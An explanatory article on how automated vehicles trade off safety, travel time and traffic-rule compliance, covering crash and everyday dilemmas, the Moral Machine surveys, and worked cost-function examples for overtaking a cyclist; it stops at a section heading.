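# Ethical dilemmas for automated vehicles: balancing safety, efficiency and rule compliance in driving decisions

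## What makes an ordinary driving decision an ethical dilemma?

An automated vehicle (AV) is driven by software, with or without a person ready to take over. On ordinary roads, there is often no single action that is best for safety, travel time and compliance with the traffic code. In an example that recurs throughout the research, an AV catches up with a slow cyclist on a two-lane road with a double solid line down the middle, which vehicles may not cross. The oncoming lane looks empty. The AV can stay behind the cyclist or break the rule and overtake.

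Staying behind the cyclist delays the passenger and everyone queuing behind the car. It can also affect the cyclist. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, point to studies in which a car that follows closely for a long time raises a cyclist's stress and sense of danger. Overtaking ends the delay and the close following, but it puts a car alongside the cyclist, risks meeting an oncoming driver round the bend, and breaks a rule that the road authority made for safety reasons. The car could instead squeeze past inside the lane. That would keep it on the lawful side of the line but leave the cyclist less room, so the rule can conflict with safety as well as with speed.

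The cyclist is a vulnerable road user, the usual term for pedestrians, cyclists and others who have no vehicle body to protect them. Much of what follows depends on that difference in protection.

### Three aims and their measures

Engineers have two main ways to put a number on safety. The simpler is time-to-collision (TTC), the seconds until two road users would collide if both kept their present speed and course. For a car approaching something ahead of it in the same lane,

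$$\text{TTC} = \frac{\text{gap}}{\text{closing speed}}$$

A car travelling at 10 metres per second towards a parked lorry 40 metres away has a time to collision (TTC) of 4 seconds. Researchers often judge a whole encounter by its lowest TTC. The TTC that counts as dangerous is partly a matter of choice. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) treats anything under 4 seconds as a concern, while *AgentDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenarios, sets its limits at 1 second for a near miss and half a second for an unsafe event.

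Time to collision (TTC) is undefined when two road users are not on a collision course, a limit that *Evaluating Pedestrian Risks in Shared Spaces Through Autonomous Vehicle Experiments* (2025) records for cars and pedestrians. A car two metres behind a cyclist and travelling at exactly the same speed therefore has no TTC, although even light braking by the cyclist could cause a crash. TTC also does not distinguish a bump at parking speed from a head-on collision if both are 4 seconds away.

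Expected harm deals with severity. It is the probability of a collision multiplied by the severity of the injury it would cause, and most authors simply call it risk. The probability comes from forecasts of where other people will move. For the severity, Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, first compute how abruptly a collision would change the speed of road user A when A meets road user B:

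$$\Delta v_A = u \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

Here $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the two masses, and $u$ is the speed of one road user relative to the other at impact, which depends on how fast each is moving and on the angle at which they collide. A second formula turns that change into a harm value $H$ between 0 and 1:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

The constants come from American crash records, and $c_{\text{area}}$ depends on which part of the vehicle takes the impact. Geisslinger and his co-authors fit one curve for people inside vehicles and another for people without protection. Even without separate curves, the fraction made of the two masses would show that a collision affects a car and a cyclist very unequally. If the car weighs 1,500 kilograms and the cyclist weighs 90 kilograms with the bicycle, the fraction is 0.94 for the cyclist and 0.06 for the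 car, so the cyclist absorbs nearly all of the difference in speed.

Multiplying severity by probability puts rare disasters and likely nuisances on one scale. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2016), Noah Goodall, a research scientist at the Virginia Transportation Research Council, reproduces an example from a Google patent. An automated vehicle has stopped behind a truck that hides the traffic light, and it could change lanes for a better view. The patent gives hitting a pedestrian a magnitude of 100,000 and a probability of 0.001 percent, so its penalty is 1. Losing the camera's current view has a magnitude of 10 and a probability of 10 percent, so its penalty is also 1. The figures are only illustrations, but this is the standard way to calculate risk.

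Efficiency is easier to measure, usually as delay, the extra time a manoeuvre takes compared with driving at the speed the car would otherwise keep. The delay grows the longer the car stays behind the cyclist.

Rule compliance needs to be measured by degree, because a yes-or-no measure would count one wheel on the line for a second the same as a kilometre in the oncoming lane. Engineers can record how far the car strays over the line and for how long. Suryana and his co-authors include only the distance over the line in their formula. They address duration in their reasoning, as a preference from expert interviews that the car return to its lane promptly.

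Comfort is a fourth aim. Planning software usually represents it by acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. Geisslinger and colleagues give comfort a lower but not negligible priority, and it rarely determines the choice in hard cases.

### Where the software settles the conflict

Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026), in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, describe the classical design as a chain of separate modules. Cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) collect data, which a localisation module combines with a map to locate the car. Perception software identifies the cyclist and the drivable road and estimates how fast everything is moving. Prediction software then projects those movements several seconds ahead. The cyclist will probably ride straight on, but might swerve round a drain cover. Planning software chooses what the car will do, and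 control software turns that choice into steering, throttle and brake commands.

The planner, the part of the driving software that chooses a trajectory, makes the trade-off between time, safety and the rule. A trajectory is a planned path and the speed at each point along it. Two overtakes that follow the same path at different speeds are therefore different trajectories, and their risks may differ considerably.

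Planners commonly compare trajectories using a cost function, a formula that gives each trajectory a number, with lower numbers preferred. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists distance, comfort, safety, energy use and the probability of a collision as typical factors. Some requirements are kept out of the formula and treated as hard constraints, which a trajectory must meet regardless of its score. For example, the car must never steer more sharply than its tyres can hold.

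If engineers encode the double line as a hard constraint, the car follows the cyclist for as long as the line lasts, even for ten kilometres. If they instead treat crossing it as one penalty among others, a long enough delay can outweigh that penalty, and the car will cross.

Earlier modules also affect the result because the planner works from their estimates. Goodall (2016), in *Can You Program Ethics Into a Self-Driving Car?*, points out that a car will rarely be certain that the other side of the road is clear. It might be 98 percent or 99.99 percent confident, and engineers must decide in advance how much confidence is enough to cross a double line. If the estimates are accurate, a car that crosses at exactly 98 percent will be wrong once in 50 crossings, compared with once in 10,000 at 99.99 percent. The stricter threshold is safer but leaves the passenger behind the cyclist more often.

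Many newer systems use end-to-end driving, in which a neural network learns to turn sensor data into driving actions as a single task. They have no separate planner whose cost function an engineer could inspect. Such a network may still produce a trajectory, and Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that many of these systems keep recognisable internal stages. But training determines much of the trade-off. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first phase in which the network imitates human drivers and a second in which reward signals favour wider safety margins, smoother motion and fewer human interventions. If the recorded drivers habitually crossed double lines to pass cyclists, imitation will push the network towards doing the same, even though no one specified how to weigh the violation.

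The same aims also serve as test criteria. Guan and colleagues object to scoring a network only by how closely its path matches a recorded one, because that score often fails to measure progress along the route, collision avoidance, rule compliance and comfort.

### Why the conflict is ethical as well as technical

A driving decision can pose an ethical dilemma when road users' interests diverge, as they do when the AV is behind the cyclist. Many difficult driving problems don't meet that condition. When another vehicle cuts in and the AV must brake at once, the engineering may be demanding, but everybody on the road benefits if the AV gets it right. *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (Suryana, Calvert and colleagues, 2025) calls such cases ethically straightforward for that reason.

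Goodall argues in *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2014) that driving at any significant speed can never be completely safe, even with better technology. At 100 kilometres per hour, a passenger car needs about three seconds to stop and a loaded tractor-trailer about eight. No sensor can show what everyone nearby will do in that time, so the software cannot rule out a crash. Every speed and road position therefore carries some risk, and the software (or its programmer, in advance) has to decide how much is acceptable and how to divide it among the people around the car. The software makes these choices constantly, with no driver overseeing each one. In Goodall's view they are ethical choices, because any activity that transfers risk from one person to another involves ethics.

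An AV cannot avoid risk by standing still. In *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014), Goodall describes an AV stopped at a red light, with queued vehicles on all sides, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. The same paper observes that a car under an absolute ban on harming people might never shift into gear, because entering traffic carries some risk. The argument shows that an AV's designers cannot avoid allocating risk, but it does not establish which allocation is right.

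The people who benefit from a manoeuvre are often not the people it might harm. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, on whom Goodall draws, distinguishes those exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide. A human driver who overtakes the cyclist makes the decision, benefits from it and bears some of the risk. When an AV overtakes, the passenger saves time and the cyclist faces the worst injuries, while the decision follows logic that a programmer may have written years earlier and far from that road.

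Designers could not avoid this by strictly obeying the law, because the law barely specifies where in its lane a car should drive, and most lanes are nearly twice as wide as the typical vehicle. Goodall discusses another Google patent, in which an AV between a large truck and a small car shifts towards the small car because a crash with it would probably be less severe. This reduces total risk but transfers some of the remaining risk from the truck driver to the driver of the small car, who never agreed to it.

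Better measurement alone cannot settle such conflicts, because no option is best on every measure. If overtaking saves a minute but adds a tiny probability of killing someone, a planner that combines both into one score needs an exchange rate between them. Official rates exist for other purposes. In 2015 the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $9.4 million and an hour of travel time at $13.30, which makes one death equivalent to roughly 700,000 hours. Goodall cautions that the figure for a death is meant for prioritizing safety improvements and does not give anyone permission to kill at that price. Any rate a designer adopts reflects a judgment about what people owe one another on the road, which cannot be derived from crash statistics.

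One person's habit of drifting towards smaller cars would hardly matter, since the typical American driver crashes only about once in 12 years by Goodall's figures. But software repeats the same choice in every vehicle that runs it. American crashes involved about 18.7 million vehicles in 2009. If every car on the road shared a habit that moved one percent of those involvements from one group of road users to another, about 187,000 would shift each year.

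*Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* (Himmelreich, 2018) argues that in self-driving cars "algorithms become policy," using the example of a car approaching a crosswalk. Above walking pace, a car cannot be guaranteed to avoid a child who runs out at the last second, yet nobody would accept walking pace everywhere. A human driver chooses a speed for one crosswalk on one occasion, but an engineer who chooses it for a fleet is doing something closer to setting a speed limit, usually without the public process that a speed limit goes through.

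All of these are everyday dilemmas, in which safety, efficiency and rule compliance favour different actions. In a crash dilemma, harm is unavoidable and the vehicle's action determines who is harmed. For example, a car may have to either hit a child or swerve into a tunnel wall and kill its passenger. Goodall (2019), in *More Than Trolleys*, considers everyday dilemmas far more common, although crash dilemmas have received most of the public attention.

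## Which dilemma cases do researchers use?

Most crash dilemmas for AVs are based on the trolley problem. In its best-known case, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander pulls a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people accept pulling the switch, but most refuse to push a heavy man off a footbridge to stop the same trolley, although that would also sacrifice one person to save five. Philosophers who use "trolley problem" strictly mean the puzzle of why the two judgments differ. Writers on AVs usually borrow only the switch case and replace the trolley with a car.

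*The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars* (Nyholm and Smids, 2016) describes a typical example. A heavy truck leaves its lane and heads for an AV with five passengers. The collision will kill all five unless the AV swerves onto the pavement, where it will kill an elderly pedestrian. *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem* (Davnall, 2019) collects several more cases. In one, by Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller, a school bus brakes suddenly in a tunnel, and the car behind can hit the bus, push an overtaking car into the wall, or steer itself and its passenger into the wall. In another, by Patrick Lin, a car can hit either an 8-year-old girl or an 80-year-old woman, and will hit both if it does nothing.

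### Putting crash dilemmas to the public

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, put such cases to 1,928 Americans in six online surveys in 2015. Of the 182 people in the first survey, 76 percent thought it more moral for an AV to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. On a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimize casualties), their median answer for the most moral way to program an AV was 85. In the second survey, of 451 people, only 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save a single pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

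People answered differently when asked what they would buy. In the third survey, 259 people imagined riding with someone else, such as a family member. On average they still rated the sacrifice as moral, but their median likelihood of buying a car that would minimize casualties was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if ten or twenty pedestrians died. In the fourth survey, 267 people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The algorithm that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car they would buy themselves.

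Participants wanted casualty-minimizing cars on the road but had a personal reason to ride in something else, which is the social dilemma of the title. Governments often solve such problems by making the cooperative choice compulsory, so the last two surveys asked about regulation. Average support for legal enforcement stayed below the midpoint of the scale, even for algorithms that would save ten lives. In the sixth survey, of 393 people, the median likelihood of considering an AV was 59 without such a regulation and 21 with it.

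Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that a law requiring casualty-minimizing cars might increase deaths overall, because it would delay the adoption of AVs, which they assume are safer than human drivers. Their conclusion also depends on how often crash dilemmas happen, which nobody knew. If they are very rare, casualty-minimizing software can save few lives, and even a short delay in adoption could cause more deaths than the software prevents. The purchase figures are weak evidence for the size of that delay, since none of the participants could buy such a car in 2015. Bonnefon and colleagues caution that the gap reflects opinion at the very beginning of a new public issue and may not last.

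The same three researchers and several colleagues then built a much larger survey as an online game. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from visitors in 233 countries and territories, in ten languages. The game shows an AV whose brakes have failed. If it stays on course, one group of characters dies, and if it swerves, another group dies. Each group has one to five members from a cast of 20 that includes children, elderly people, doctors, criminals and pets. The player clicks on the outcome they think the car should choose.

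A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the software draws the other 12 from about 26 million possibilities, with two dilemmas testing each of six factors: the characters' sex, age, fitness, social status, species and number. In every dilemma, the software also randomly chooses which group dies if the car does nothing, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Because the software varies these nine factors independently, the researchers could estimate the effect of each one averaged over the others. They express each effect as the difference between two probabilities, such as the probability that players spare young characters minus the probability that they spare old ones.

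For age, that difference was 0.49, which means players spared the young about three times in four when choosing between a young group and an old one. Sparing the young was one of the three strongest preferences, along with sparing humans over pets and sparing more lives over fewer. Players had only weak preferences for sparing pedestrians over passengers and for staying on course over swerving.

Awad and colleagues also compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, and the Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and territories that France influenced. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster. Players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less inclined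 to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally.

The Moral Machine sample is huge, but it consists of people who chose to play an online game, and the researchers warn policymakers against treating it as the final word on what societies want. Another problem is that players who think a car should ignore age still have to pick one of the two groups. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised format and concluded that the trolley-type format itself had produced the apparent wish to treat lives unequally. In 2017, a German government commission had proposed that AVs must not distinguish between people by personal features such as age, and the Moral Machine results seemed to show strong public opposition to this rule. If Bigman and Gray are right, much of that opposition may come from the game's format.

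### Certainty, rarity and responsibility

In a crash dilemma, the reader knows exactly what each action will cause, but real software would have to estimate it. Nyholm and Smids list what the AV in their truck case could not know. The truck may carry a load of unknown weight, and its driver may brake or steer back at the last moment. The road may be slippery. The passengers' chances of survival depend on their age and on whether they wear seat belts, and the pedestrian might jump out of the way. The AV therefore chooses between risks, and the answer to a case with certain deaths may not apply. Nyholm and Smids expect that many people who would reject a swerve that was certain to kill the pedestrian would accept one with a 1 percent chance of killing him.

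A planner that only minimized expected deaths could not reproduce that pattern. Suppose staying in the lane would certainly kill all five passengers. Swerving would cause 1 expected death if the pedestrian is certain to die, 0.1 if his risk of death is 10 percent, and 0.01 if it is 1 percent. All of these are below 5, so the planner would swerve in all three cases.

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, argues that trolley cases remain useful even so. In the standard theory of decisions under risk, a planner chooses the action with the highest value of

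$$\sum_{i} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

Here each $\omega_i$ is a possible state of the world, $cr(\omega_i)$ is the probability the planner assigns to it, and $u(x_i)$ is the moral value of the action's outcome in that state. Keeling argues that somebody has to decide what $u$ should measure before the probabilities are useful, and that trolley cases can help with that decision.

The truck case shows both the strength and the limits of this reply. Let $u$ treat a pedestrian whom the AV kills by swerving as $w$ times as bad as a passenger whom the truck kills. If $p$ is the probability that the swerve kills the pedestrian, the planner swerves only when $w \cdot p < 5$. With $w = 20$, it does not swerve when the pedestrian's death is certain ($w \cdot p = 20$), but it does when the risk is 10 percent ($w \cdot p = 2$). Both results match the judgments that contradicted simple counting. But a person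 who rejects the certain killing shows only that their $w$ is greater than 5. At a 30 percent risk, the car would swerve if $w$ were 10 and stay if $w$ were 40. Cases with certain outcomes can therefore show that a consideration matters, but they provide only some of the information a planner needs about how much it matters.

Davnall doubts that questions about outcomes can be separated so cleanly from questions about risk. She borrows an example from the legal scholar Barbara Fried, in which a city considers building a sports stadium. Large building projects sometimes kill workers. If the choice is described only by its outcomes, the city is deciding whether to trade a life or two for a lot of entertainment, which sounds monstrous. In practice, the city, the developers and the builders' union would argue about how much to spend on safety, which is already a moral question.

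Critics also say that such crashes hardly ever happen. Himmelreich (2018), in *Never Mind the Trolley*, attributes this objection to Goodall and rejects it, because a rare event will still occur in the long run and the software must then respond somehow. No one knows how rare these crashes are. Awad and colleagues observe that drivers who die in a crash cannot report whether they faced a dilemma, and survivors may not have noticed one.

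Himmelreich argues that the two requirements of a crash dilemma might be inconsistent, since a collision must be unavoidable and the car must still have enough control to choose its victim. At low speed, the car has time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure the passenger, while hitting a pedestrian might be fatal. At a speed high enough to kill the passenger too, the car may have too little control left to choose. If a system failure makes the collision unavoidable, the systems needed to choose a victim have probably failed too. Himmelreich leaves the question open because it depends on engineering facts that a philosopher cannot settle.

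Davnall goes further and argues that physics removes the dilemma. If an obstacle lies within the car's stopping distance, any swerve that avoids it must be sharp for the car's speed. Tyres have limited grip, and grip used for turning is not available for braking. A sharp swerve therefore risks a skid, and a skidding car among pedestrians is more dangerous than one that brakes in a straight line and hits something predictable at a lower speed. On this view, the car should always brake and stay straight, whoever is in front of it. Davnall limits the argument to cases with a single vehicle, so it does not settle the truck or tunnel cases, which involve other vehicles.

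Keeling argues that it doesn't matter whether these crashes happen. The ideal gas law describes particles that take up no space, and although no such gas exists, the law predicts how real gases behave over a wide range of conditions. A made-up crash can likewise isolate a consideration that also matters in real crashes. The comparison is only partly persuasive, because there is no independent way to check a moral intuition as physicists check the gas law against measurements.

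Responsibility is harder to add to these cases. The switch case leaves out who let the trolley run away and why a bystander could reach the switch. The philosopher Allen Wood points out that in real life the law would forbid bystanders to touch the switch and would hold them criminally responsible for any death they caused. Nyholm and Smids argue that AV designers cannot ignore responsibility. After a serious crash, people will want to know who was at fault, and manufacturers, users and the society that allowed the cars on its roads all need to know beforehand what they will be responsible for. A bystander also decides alone and in seconds, while the people who determine an AV's behaviour, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and citizens, have years and can consider anything they think relevant. Himmelreich concludes from this that crash dilemmas are about what one person thinks is right,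 whereas a society whose members disagree about that needs a fair way to reach a compromise.

The Moral Machine took some account of fault by varying whether pedestrians were crossing legally. A well-built case can reveal much more, as Lawlor (2021) shows in *The Ethics of Automated Vehicles*. Seven adults are waiting to cross a road. One sees a car coming, judges correctly that there is time, and runs to the far lane. Five follow too late and end up in front of the car, and one stays on the pavement. The car can hit the five, swerve into the far lane and hit the first runner, or mount the pavement and hit the person who waited. If only the number of deaths matters, the last two options are equally good. Lawlor expects nearly everyone to find hitting the person on the pavement worse. His explanation is that pavements, crossings and traffic islands are safe spaces that should stay safe even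 when a swerve would save more lives. He extends the idea to the first runner, who was out of the car's way, and concludes that AVs should not swerve if doing so puts someone else at risk.

The psychologist Julian De Freitas and colleagues want to drop crash dilemmas from engineering and policy. In *Doubting Driverless Dilemmas* (2020), they call the arguments for using these dilemmas too contrived to be of practical use. In an earlier paper that Keeling quotes, De Freitas, Sam Anthony and George Alvarez say that any driver's main safety goal is to avoid harm, and that thinking about trolley dilemmas is very unlikely to make AVs better at it. Keeling accepts the second claim but uses a dilemma to dispute the first. A motorcyclist is skidding towards a crowd, and an AV could either accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing one person and saving many, or brake. If avoiding harm were all that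 mattered, the AV would have to kill the motorcyclist, and few people would accept that. Keeling's example does refute harm reduction as a complete moral theory, but it doesn't answer the practical objection, because it doesn't show a company how to prevent crashes.

### Small shifts across a fleet

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2019) offer a different defence in *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care*. They accept that a single car may never face a clean choice between two deaths, but they consider the whole fleet. As in Goodall's example of a habit shared by every car, a change of position too small to matter in one vehicle can affect who is hurt across millions.

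In a hypothetical example, a fleet overtakes cyclists 100 million times a year, and 12 cyclists and 2 oncoming drivers die as a result. An engineer then changes the software so that every car keeps 20 centimetres further from the cyclist and therefore closer to the oncoming lane. The next year, 8 cyclists and 5 oncoming drivers die. The cyclist's risk in any one pass has fallen from 12 to 8 in 100 million, too small a change for anyone on the road to notice. Over the year, though, the new setting has prevented four cyclist deaths and caused three more driver deaths.

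The bull bar in the title is a metal frame that some drivers fit to the front of an off-road vehicle. It protects the vehicle but makes a collision worse for a pedestrian, so a driver who fits one changes the harm to other people without choosing a victim.

This defence answers the objection from rarity well, because it doesn't depend on an emergency. Davnall's objection from physics doesn't apply either, because a car can move 20 centimetres without straining its tyres. The defence also restores some certainty, since a manufacturer with enough data can predict roughly how many cyclists will die, though not which ones.

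It gives less support to the surveys. Someone who plays the Moral Machine chooses which group will certainly die, whereas a fleet's settings spread tiny risks over everyone who uses the road, and the same person may be a cyclist one day and an oncoming driver the next. People might reasonably accept a trade between risks that they would refuse between known victims. Someone must also still take responsibility for the choice of 20 centimetres. Philosophers still disagree about how far the comparison with trolleys helps, and Nyholm (2023), in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*, devotes a chapter to the disputes.

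### Everyday cases

If the fleet argument is right, most of the choices that determine who gets hurt are made in ordinary driving. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) similarly complain that the attention given to extreme scenarios can hide choices about following distance, busy intersections and yielding to pedestrians, which together determine how safe and fair the roads are.

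Himmelreich explains why such cases are difficult for software even though people handle them with little thought. A human driver understands "slow down" without a number, but an engineer has to specify how much, which depends on whether another car is close behind and how likely pedestrians are on that street at that hour. Software that learns from human drivers doesn't need an engineer to write this rule, but it copies the drivers' faults. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield to pedestrians varied with the pedestrian's age and race.

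Overtaking a cyclist across a solid line brings safety, efficiency and rule compliance into conflict. Goodall used this case to ask how certain it must be that the other lane is clear before a car crosses the line. Suryana and colleagues at Delft University of Technology interviewed 18 experts about a version in which the passenger is hurrying to a meeting.

In a similar case, the obstacle is a parked lorry or road works instead of a cyclist, and the car can either wait or cross the centre line to get round. A cyclist eventually turns off or reaches a place where passing is legal, but a broken-down lorry may stay for hours, and a car that treats the line as a hard constraint could be stuck for just as long. Passing no longer puts a cyclist at risk, but it still puts oncoming drivers at risk, as well as anyone who steps out from behind the lorry. Lawlor uses this case to compare the strength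 of two rules. He says that drivers may often move onto the other side of the road to get round an obstacle, but that the norm against driving on the pavement is much stronger.

At a crosswalk with a hidden view, the conflict is mainly between safety and efficiency. Himmelreich uses it as a leading example, and Suryana and colleagues take it up from there. The size of the conflict follows from the distance a car needs to stop:

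$$d = v\,t_r + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

In this formula, $v$ is the speed, $t_r$ the reaction time and $b$ the braking deceleration. Suppose the car reacts in half a second and brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. If a parked van hides pedestrians until they are 10 metres ahead, the car can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 32 kilometres per hour or less. If the van hides them until they are 5 metres ahead, the maximum speed falls to about 20 kilometres per hour. A car that always drove slowly enough to stop would crawl past every parked van near a crosswalk, which the drivers behind might not expect.

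Himmelreich adds that the law can give manufacturers an incentive to design cars that treat people unfairly. American courts base damages partly on the income that a victim's dependents have lost, so a collision with a high earner costs the manufacturer more. A company that wanted to keep its liability constant across neighbourhoods would have a reason to make its cars more careful at crosswalks in rich areas than in poor ones.

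Safety and efficiency also conflict in another of Himmelreich's cases, a left turn across oncoming traffic in a country that drives on the right. The turning car must let oncoming vehicles go first, but traffic law leaves the driver to judge how big a gap is enough. If the car needs 5 seconds to clear the junction and oncoming traffic is moving at 50 kilometres per hour, the nearest oncoming vehicle must be at least 70 metres away. Each extra second of margin adds about 14 metres. Gaps that large may be rare on a busy road, and the car holds up everyone behind it while it waits. If it accepts a smaller gap, the oncoming driver bears part of the risk but gains nothing from the turn.

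On a motorway where everyone else is speeding, obeying the limit can create some danger. A car at 100 kilometres per hour among others at 115 encourages tailgating and frequent overtaking. Keeping pace would remove the speed difference and shorten the trip, but the car would break the law and carry about a third more energy into any crash. Rule compliance therefore conflicts with efficiency, and there are safety reasons for either choice. This is an example of what Nyholm and Smids call compatibility problems in mixed traffic, where automated cars share the road with human drivers.

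Himmelreich lists busy intersections among the everyday cases, as do Li and Okhrin. The difficulty is greatest at junctions without traffic lights. Priority rules determine who should go first, but in heavy traffic human drivers often edge forward until somebody lets them in. A car that waits for a completely clear road may hardly move, while one that edges forward may force others to brake. Other people may also learn to take advantage of a cautious car. Himmelreich raises the possibility that pedestrians will step out in front of AVs once they know the cars will always stop. Recordings of human traffic cannot show how people will behave around such cars.

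### A worked example with the cyclist

The cyclist case is the most useful of these for comparing methods because it involves all three aims and puts three different people at risk. Suppose the no-passing zone is 300 metres long, the cyclist rides at 13 kilometres per hour, and the car would otherwise drive at 45. The car covers the zone in 24 seconds at its own speed and in 83 seconds at the cyclist's, so following the cyclist adds 59 seconds, or about a minute.

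The planner chooses among three trajectories. In FOLLOW, the car stays behind the cyclist to the end of the zone. In WIDE PASS, it crosses the line by 1.5 metres and leaves the cyclist plenty of room. In CLOSE PASS, it passes close to the cyclist without leaving its lane. Either pass delays the car by 5 seconds, because it slows briefly before pulling out.

| Option | Expected harm, total | Delay | Line crossing | Harm to occupants | Harm to cyclist | Harm to oncoming driver |
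|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLLOW | 1 | 60 s | 0 m | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| WIDE PASS | 2 | 5 s | 1.5 m | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| CLOSE PASS | 10 | 5 s | 0 m | 0.2 | 9.8 | 0 |

All the numbers in the table are invented for illustration. Expected harm has no natural unit here, and the scale sets the total for FOLLOW at 1. A score of 2 could mean a fairly likely bruise or a very unlikely death. The example leaves out comfort and any traffic queuing behind the car.

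Each of the three options is worse than each of the others in at least one respect. FOLLOW has the lowest total harm and is lawful, but it takes 55 seconds longer than either pass. WIDE PASS is quick, but it has twice the harm of FOLLOW and is the only option that breaks the rule. CLOSE PASS is quick and lawful, but it has five times the harm of WIDE PASS, nearly all of it to the cyclist.

The safest option overall is not the safest for the cyclist, whose risk is 0.9 with a car close behind for more than a minute and 0.6 when the car passes wide. However, WIDE PASS raises the occupants' risk from 0.1 to 0.6 and exposes an oncoming driver, who was in no danger before, to a risk of 0.8.

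## How does a planner weigh safety, time and rules against one another?

Since none of the three options is best on every count, the planner needs a common scale for comparing them. The usual choice is a weighted sum, a cost function that multiplies each aim by a weight and adds the results:

$$J = w_1 \cdot \text{harm} + w_2 \cdot \text{delay} + w_3 \cdot \text{violation}$$

Each weight works as an exchange rate. If a second of delay costs 1 and a unit of expected harm costs 10, the car will accept up to ten seconds of waiting to avoid one unit of harm. Let $w$ be the cost of each metre by which the car crosses the line. The three options then cost:

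| Option | Cost with a harm weight of 10 | Cost with a harm weight of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| FOLLOW | 70 | 65 |
| WIDE PASS | 25 + 1.5w | 15 + 1.5w |
| CLOSE PASS | 105 | 55 |

With a harm weight of 10, CLOSE PASS never has the lowest total. WIDE PASS has a lower total than FOLLOW when $25 + 1.5w < 70$, so the car overtakes if $w$ is below 30 and waits if it is above 30.

With a harm weight of 5, waiting is penalized more than passing close, so the car never follows, whatever the penalty for crossing the line. It passes wide if $w$ is below about 26.7 and close if $w$ is above that. An engineer who raised $w$ from 20 to 30 to make the car more law-abiding would get a car that stays on its side of the line but causes five times as much expected harm. The change increases the penalty for passing wide but doesn't reduce the penalty for waiting, so the car passes close instead. This can happen whenever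 the harm weight is below about 6.1, because CLOSE PASS saves 55 seconds compared with FOLLOW and adds 9 units of harm.

### Searching for the cheapest trajectory

A real planner has far more than three options, since the car can pull out earlier or later, pass at many speeds and leave a gap of any size. One common method is to generate many candidate trajectories, discard those the car cannot drive, score the rest and keep the best-scoring one.

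For their cyclist simulation, Suryana and colleagues use a graph search instead. The planner joins short precomputed pieces of motion, such as a gentle curve to the left, into longer and longer paths. An algorithm called A* always extends the path with the lowest sum of cost so far and estimated cost still to come, so it can ignore most of the poor routes. The cost has four terms, for length, smoothness, clearance from obstacles and traffic rules. The standard version of this planner used one weight for the last two terms, and the Delft team gave each its own. With a shared weight, an engineer could not make the car more likely to cross a line without also making it more likely to pass close to a cyclist.

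Any plan soon goes out of date, because the cyclist may wobble and the car never follows its path exactly. Model predictive control deals with this by replanning, often 10 to 100 times a second. The software measures where the car is and uses a model of the car's motion to predict what a series of steering and speed commands would do, typically over the next few seconds. It finds the series with the lowest cost, carries out only the first command, and repeats the calculation from the new position.

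Németh (2023), in *Coordinated Control Design for Ethical Maneuvering of Autonomous Vehicles*, writes out a full example. Over $N$ steps, the controller minimizes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_1\,(y_{\text{ref},k} - y_k)^2 + Q_2\,(v_{\max} - v_k)^2 + Q_3\,\delta_k^2$$

Here $y_k$ is the car's sideways position at step $k$, $y_{\text{ref},k}$ is its target position, $v_k$ is its speed, $v_{\max}$ is the speed limit, and $\delta_k$ is the steering angle. The designer chooses the weights $Q_1$, $Q_2$ and $Q_3$. Hard constraints keep the car under the speed limit, on the road and clear of every other road user. If no trajectory meets all these constraints, the car brakes as hard as it can and holds its direction, so that people nearby can predict where it will go and protect themselves.

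The short horizon can distort the trade-off between time and rules. Following the cyclist through the whole no-passing zone adds 60 seconds, but only about 7 of them fall within the first ten seconds of driving. The 5 seconds that a pass adds may all fall there. To a planner with a ten-second horizon, overtaking therefore appears to save about 2 seconds instead of 55. The planner may reject the pass at every step and stay behind the cyclist for the entire zone, even though its weights favour overtaking. Engineers can add a final term to the objective function that estimates what lies beyond the horizon. They can also leave the overall route to a planner that looks further ahead, as Suryana and colleagues do with a graph search that finds a path to the goal for the predictive controller to follow.

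### Constraints that hold and constraints that bend

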